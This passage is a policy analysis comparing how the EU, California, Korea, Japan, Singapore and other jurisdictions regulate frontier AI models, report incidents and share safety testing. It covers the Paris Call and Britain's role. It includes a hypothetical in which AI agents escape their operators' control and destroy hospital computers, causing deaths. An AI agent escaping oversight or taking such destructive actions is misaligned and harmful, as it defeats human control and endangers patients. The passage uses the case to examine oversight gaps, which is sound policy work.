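The AI Office has been able to fine developers since August 2026, so its actions could now test Leicht's prediction about enforcement. If it orders an expensive change to a model and the developer complies, the prediction will look too pessimistic. If it drops the order after American pressure, that will be strong evidence for the prediction. The office's requests for information so far don't test the prediction, because a large developer can answer them with little effort.

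Researchers can measure the frontier premium by comparing the best models with those that anyone can download. They can also estimate how long American companies would take to replace Korean memory or Japanese materials, although the companies involved hold much of the information. They could study whether foreign regulation makes American voters or legislators more hostile to safety rules, but it would be hard to separate that effect from their views on Europe, trade and technology companies.

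Better evidence wouldn't settle the other disagreements. Leicht thinks a middle power should use its leverage mainly for its own interests, while someone who cares equally about people everywhere might accept a worse trade deal for Canada in return for a safer model worldwide. Forethought and Brookings also differ over how much an ally should risk an alliance that protects it. Japanese voters could agree on the likely effects of threatening to withhold chipmaking equipment and still disagree about whether to make the threat.

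## Does adopting foreign rules strengthen global oversight or fragment it?

Each of the five countries has mostly written its own rules and negotiated with developers on its own. If those rules are compatible, regulators could share evidence and cover one another's gaps. Otherwise, developers will fill in overlapping paperwork while each regulator sees only what happens in its own country. So far, governments agree much more on which subjects to address than on what developers must do.

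### What have twenty jurisdictions written?

The most detailed evidence is the August 2026 mapping by Schwab and colleagues, which covers twenty jurisdictions, counting the EU as one. Five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and ministry websites between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They found 101 relevant laws, guidelines, strategies and bills, and extracted 382 provisions on four subjects: assessing systemic risk, testing models, prohibiting dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents.

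Language models proposed many of the classifications, and a researcher checked each one against the original text. Outside experts reviewed the results for every country. The team also recorded 205 cases in which a completed search found nothing, so readers can tell a real gap from a country nobody examined.

Eleven jurisdictions have at least one provision on all four subjects. But only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22 percent, are binding, and the EU and Brazil account for 44 of those. Ten jurisdictions, including Japan, have no binding provisions of their own. All 25 of Japan's provisions are in guidance or strategy documents. Korea has eight binding provisions. Australia has 45 provisions, but the binding ones apply only to particular sectors, such as online safety.

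Even where a government has covered a subject, its provisions often don't require anyone to act. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment require the assessor to send the result to a named authority. Of the 136 on testing, 90 let companies or agencies do their own testing. More than half of the prohibitions don't assign anyone to look for violations. Only one of the eleven evaluation bodies, the EU's, can act on what it finds.

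The study measures what governments have written, and practice may differ. A Japanese company may obey guidance that the researchers count as non-binding, while an understaffed regulator may never enforce a statute. The researchers derived their four subjects partly from the EU's AI Act, which helps explain why the EU's coverage looks the most complete. They left out defence and relied on AI-assisted translation for Korean documents. They also chose the jurisdictions by hand, so the 22 percent is not a global estimate.

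The data also predate Australia's six proposed duties and Japan's planned bill. An updated mapping would show more governments trying to bind model developers, but neither proposal would add to the 85 binding provisions until a parliament passed it.

### Which rules would apply to two different models?

Suppose two American companies each release a chatbot in December 2026. Both earn more than $500 million a year and have millions of users in Europe and Asia. One trained its model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and the other with 3 × 10²⁶, six times as many.

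| Jurisdiction | Model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ | Model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Presumed to carry systemic risk, so the company must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it | The same duties |
| California | No frontier duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report at release, and report critical safety incidents |
| Korea | Outside Article 32; the company must tell users about generative AI and label its output | The same transparency duties; Article 32 also applies if the model uses state-of-the-art technology and could have a grave impact |
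| Japan | A duty to cooperate with the government, with no penalty | The same duty; the planned bill might add more |
| Singapore | Voluntary framework for generative AI | The same framework |

The smaller model faces the EU's heaviest duties but no frontier duties in California or Korea. Compute is an unreliable basis for that exemption, because a company with better training data or methods could use a sixth of the compute and still build the model that is better at hacking. Only the EU would then require the company to test for that ability.

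The EU and Korea could close the gap by agreeing on a number. Aligning either of them with Singapore would be harder, because Singapore's framework covers models according to what they produce. Schwab and colleagues point out that this framework includes a small generative tool but would exclude a much more general model that generated no content.

Differences in wording cause similar trouble even where the rules contain no numbers. Four of the regimes in the mapping address loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Ethics documents in the United Arab Emirates say that AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people. New South Wales asks its agencies about real-time kill switches and limits on self-replication. India calls for a person to approve critical actions, and the EU's Code of Practice tells developers when not to proceed. A developer could satisfy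 any one of these without satisfying the others.

### Who would hear about a serious incident?

Suppose the company with the larger model learns on 1 December 2026 that agents running on that model have escaped their operators' control. The agents have permanently wiped the computers of five hospitals, one in each jurisdiction in the table above, and a patient has died at each hospital.

| Jurisdiction | Who must receive the developer's report? | Latest date for a first report |
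|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Office | 3 December if the damage counts as serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; otherwise 11 December, because someone died |
| California | Office of Emergency Services | 16 December; if people are still in imminent danger, the company must alert an authority by 2 December |
| Korea | Science ministry, if Article 32 applies | No known deadline |
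| Japan | Nobody under AI law | None |
| Singapore | Nobody under AI law | None |

The EU's Code of Practice gives signatories two days to report the worst infrastructure failures and ten days to report a death. Companies that haven't signed it have no fixed deadline in the EU. From 1 January 2027, New York's 72-hour reporting rule could apply to a similar incident in that state.

Korea's position is the least clear, because the ministry may not have finished its detailed rules. Schwab and colleagues conclude that the act itself creates no channel for reporting incidents, and the only Korean reporting provision they found is in voluntary guidelines for financial companies.

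The hospitals in Seoul, Tokyo and Singapore might have to report the attack under cybersecurity or health law, but they would know only that their computers had failed. The developer has the logs of what the agents did, and no AI law would require it to send them to the Japanese or Singaporean government.

No authority would be sure to see all five cases. The AI Office would know about the European hospital and California about its own hospital, and each might treat the failure as local. Schwab and colleagues found that none of the twenty jurisdictions has an instrument that creates a body to combine reports across developers and models. If the smaller model had wiped the computers, only the AI Office would have been entitled to a report.

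### What could governments gain from sharing rules?

If one report satisfied five regulators, developers would save money, but regulators would gain more because they could compare reports. In the hospital case, an official who saw all five reports on the same day would suspect the model at once and could warn every other hospital that used it.

Countries with little power over developers could also influence them through the EU. Schwab and colleagues describe a proposal by Iradukunda for a government to keep its own database of serious incidents, sorted by the harm categories in the EU's Code, and share it with the AI Office. Canada, for example, can't order OpenAI to fix a model, but Canadian evidence might persuade the AI Office to do so. Iradukunda warns that the richer partner in such an arrangement tends to set the agenda and choose the methods. The AI Office might give little attention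 to a flaw that appeared only in Kiswahili, even if it mattered a great deal to people in Nairobi.

Countries also have a reason to align their rules early, because Christoph expects separate compliance packages for each country to become costly to merge. Australia and Japan are still drafting their duties, so they could choose the same incident definition and reporting form before any developer has built a system for either country.

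### How could copying make oversight worse?

A country that copies a law also copies its mistakes. For example, neither California's law nor the EU's includes a duty to report near misses. If every country used the same definition of an incident, no regulator would collect the reports that could show the definition was too narrow.

Shared tests carry a similar risk because every institute that uses the same test can miss the same flaw. Suppose any one test has a 70 percent chance of finding a dangerous flaw in a model. If five institutes use independent methods, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 percent. If all five use the same test and make the same errors, the chance is 30 percent. The institutes could pool their staff to build a better test that finds 90 percent of flaws, but the chance that they all miss the flaw would still be 10 percent.

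In practice, safety tests are never fully independent, because testers read the same research, often use the same benchmarks, and may hire the same contractors. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tests models for developers under voluntary agreements and also has a contract to help the EU's AI Office assess loss-of-control risks. Governments with different laws could therefore end up relying on the judgement of the same few dozen people. This is an argument for sharing results and formats while keeping some variety in the tests.

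Copying can also produce laws that nobody can enforce. A government could copy a requirement that developers report serious incidents and still lack an office to read the reports. Schwab and colleagues argue that a reporting duty needs a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. Of the 27 reporting provisions they found, only three state both a deadline and a consequence. Two of these are European, and the third applies to Brazilian courts.

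Some bills that copy foreign rules have not become law. A government AI bill has been before Chile's legislature since 2024. One Chilean expert told researchers that the government's revised text closely followed the EU act, and that academics, companies and civil society groups all opposed it at public hearings. The administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported the bill.

### Is variety an experiment or a loophole?

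If countries adopt different rules, it could become clearer which ones work. India's AI guidelines propose a national incident database that carries no threat of punishment, in the hope that companies will report more openly. The EU threatens large fines for failing to report. Korea's voluntary financial guidelines ask companies to report when they think a serious incident *may* occur, which is stricter on this point than anything in the EU's rules. In a few years, researchers could compare the incident reports that each approach had produced.

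Comparing incident totals across countries could show whether fines discourage reporting only if the countries counted incidents in the same way. If India logged every chatbot error and the EU logged only deaths and destroyed infrastructure, comparing their totals would not show the effect of fines. So even governments that want to experiment with different rules need some common definitions.

Developers can't always choose the weakest rule, since the strictest market may determine how a company tests a model that it sells everywhere. They can avoid strict rules more easily when those rules depend on where a company does its work, because a developer could train or test a model in a country with no oversight.

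When one country's approval counts in another, companies have a reason to seek out the most lenient assessor. The EU has long let a manufacturer of medical devices choose among private assessors in any member state, whose approval is valid in all of them. In 2012 journalists from the BMJ, a medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant with serious safety problems and found assessors willing to approve it. If Australia agreed to accept any foreign institute's test of a frontier model, a developer would have the same reason to take its model to the most lenient institute.

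### What has the network of safety institutes produced?

The main link between the institutes is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. All five countries belong, along with the EU, France, Kenya, the UK and the United States.

Its members have run three joint tests:

- **November 2024.** American, British and Singaporean experts tested one of Meta's downloadable Llama models on general knowledge, made-up answers and languages. They found that small differences in method could change the results.
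- **February 2025.** Singapore, Japan and the UK led a test of how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The testers used thousands of translated prompts in ten languages, including Korean, Malay and Kiswahili, and compared human judgements with those of an AI grader.
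- **July 2025.** Members tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks, as the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

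The members ran these tests to improve methods, not to decide whether a model was safe enough to sell. The language test gave middle powers safety checks they could not easily get from California, because Singapore, Japan and Kenya have speakers and researchers who can test models in their own languages.

In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance on best practice. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute, says the guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, keep results comparable, bring out a model's full abilities and log what happened. Testers who differ on such details may reach opposite conclusions about the same model, for example if a British tester gives an agent ten attempts at breaking into a server and a Korean tester gives it one.

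Members also published separate papers on open questions. Singapore's institute wrote about testing a whole AI system, such as a bank's chatbot with its databases and filters, rather than just the model. Canada's institute argued that evaluators should publish as much as possible but withhold details that would help someone build a weapon or defeat a safeguard. France's institute advised evaluators with little time or money to start by asking what decision the test will inform. The network plans further guidance, particularly on agents.

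AISI does not name the United States among the nine participants in the 2025 agent test, but the American institute hosted a network meeting in San Diego that December. NIST (2026) said afterwards that the consensus there reflected much of the institute's work, and that the institute would keep advocating for "U.S. interests" in the network. The Seoul guidance also builds on a NIST document. Middle powers that adopt the network's methods will therefore import some American ones, though they will have more say over them than they have over a law passed in Brussels or Sacramento.

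Neither the network nor most of its members have power over developers. No developer appears to have delayed or changed a model because of a joint test. The network's guidance could still become important if a government with enforcement powers relied on it, and Australia's planned regulator will need some standard for independent evaluation.

### Could countries accept one another's reports and tests?

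In 2025 the OECD published a common framework for reporting AI incidents, with 29 criteria such as what happened, who was harmed and which system was involved. Ministries in Canada and Japan, for example, could both use it now. But it doesn't require developers to report incidents, and public databases still rely heavily on news reports. One such database, the AI Incident Database, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The increase could mean more harm, more use of AI or more attention from journalists.

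*Mutual recognition* goes further than a common form, because each government agrees to accept the other's checks in place of its own. No two governments appear to have such an agreement for frontier models, but some do for simpler products. Finland, Germany and Korea, for example, have agreed to recognise Singapore's cybersecurity label for smart home devices. A manufacturer with a Singaporean label for its camera can get the German one without repeating all the tests.

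Article 39 of the EU's AI Act similarly lets an assessor in a country that has an agreement with the EU carry out the checks that the act requires for some high-risk systems. That could help a Canadian company that sells hiring or medical software in Europe, but the article doesn't cover the evaluation of frontier models. California's SB 53 lets state officials accept compliance with equivalent federal rules on reporting incidents, but has no such clause for foreign rules.

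Governments can't accept each other's test results for frontier models as easily as they can for cameras, mostly because they haven't said what a model must do to pass. A developer may also update a model every few weeks, so a British test in March may not describe the version Australians are using in May.

Regulators would find it easier to accept foreign test results than foreign judgments about whether a model is safe enough. An Australian regulator, for example, could accept a British report as proof that someone had tested whether a model could help people make biological weapons, and then decide for itself whether the remaining risk was acceptable. It could also repeat a sample of the tests to catch errors.

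### ASEAN's shared guidance

Southeast Asia shows how far voluntary rules can spread through a region. ASEAN published a guide on AI governance and ethics in February 2024 and an expanded version for generative AI in early 2025. The second guide's nine parts closely match the nine in Singapore's 2024 framework. Singapore's neighbours adopted a Singaporean text in this case, although Singapore is usually described as a country that maps its own tools to others' standards.

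ASEAN's two AI guides give companies a common vocabulary for a region of nearly 700 million people. A company that sells a customer service bot in Jakarta, Manila and Singapore can use the same checklist in all three cities. But neither guide binds governments or companies, and ASEAN has no regulator that could investigate a developer.

The guides haven't produced uniform law either. Vietnam passed its own AI law in December 2025, with duties that depend on a system's risk, while Singapore still has no general AI statute. ASEAN's leaders agreed in October 2025 to set up an AI safety network, which Malaysia offered to host. The network could eventually test models in languages that American developers neglect, though it doesn't appear to have published any tests yet.

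### What does the Paris Call promise?

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which came out of a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron on 9 November 2026, addresses several of the gaps in the hospital example. Its text, which appears in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits governments and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models that builds on existing frameworks. They also agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository for them.

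Signatories recognise the value of classifying incidents in the same way and quickly sharing information about serious ones. The text includes "precursor signals of serious harm", which could cover near misses that existing laws overlook. Developers promise to be able to shut down their models, even during training and internal use, where it is uncertain whether the AI Act applies.

The declaration's wording gives developers a lot of discretion. They will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with their existing arrangements, so a company could sign without admitting any new testers. On incident sharing, the signatories will only explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that the declaration sets no shared risk limits and reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety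 group, thinks it is too weak.

Accounts of who signed also differ. The Dutch government lists nine governments, including Canada, Japan and the UK, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Stanciuc counts six countries, not including Japan or the UK, and ten companies. The official list is probably more reliable on which governments signed. Australia, Korea and Singapore are on neither list. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions, but the United States did not sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta.

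The Call was less than a month old in early December, and its repository and alert system do not appear to exist yet. Canada and Japan could test the Call's value without waiting for the others by publishing their evaluations in a shared format and agreeing on what counts as a serious incident. Japan could then write that definition into its bill.

### Can Britain lead?

The UK has the best record of helping other countries test AI. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the UK's institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, and report that safety organisations around the world use its testing tools. Several countries set up their own institutes with British help. In April 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the UK would work on AI security with middle powers such as France, Germany and Canada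 (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). She said many countries wanted to learn from the institute after it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The UK also promised best-practice guidance by July, and the network delivered it in Seoul.

Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (October 2026) argues that middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them do so. Britain could offer its testing methods and train other countries' evaluators, but it could not guarantee access to models, because its own institute depends on developers' goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think that arrangement is under threat. If an American company stopped cooperating, every country that relied on British tests would lose them at the same time.

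Chatham House has been more pessimistic about wider agreement. In March, it judged that the political economy of AI made international coordination "close to impossible" because the United States and China put national advantage first (Chatham House, 2026). It advised governments to prepare for a crisis that might make them willing to act. By December, in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), it saw an opportunity in Britain's presidency of the G20, which includes both countries. Britain could use the position to seek global guardrails against losing control of AI, but would need Washington and Beijing to take part.

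The two views are compatible if the incidents of 2026 have frightened governments enough to change their minds. The evidence of such a change is stronger in Australia and Japan than in the United States. Middle powers can agree on a common format for incident reports or test reports without American or Chinese consent, and they could use both to check the models their citizens already use. They would need the cooperation of a developer or its home government to learn about a dangerous model while it is still in the laboratory.
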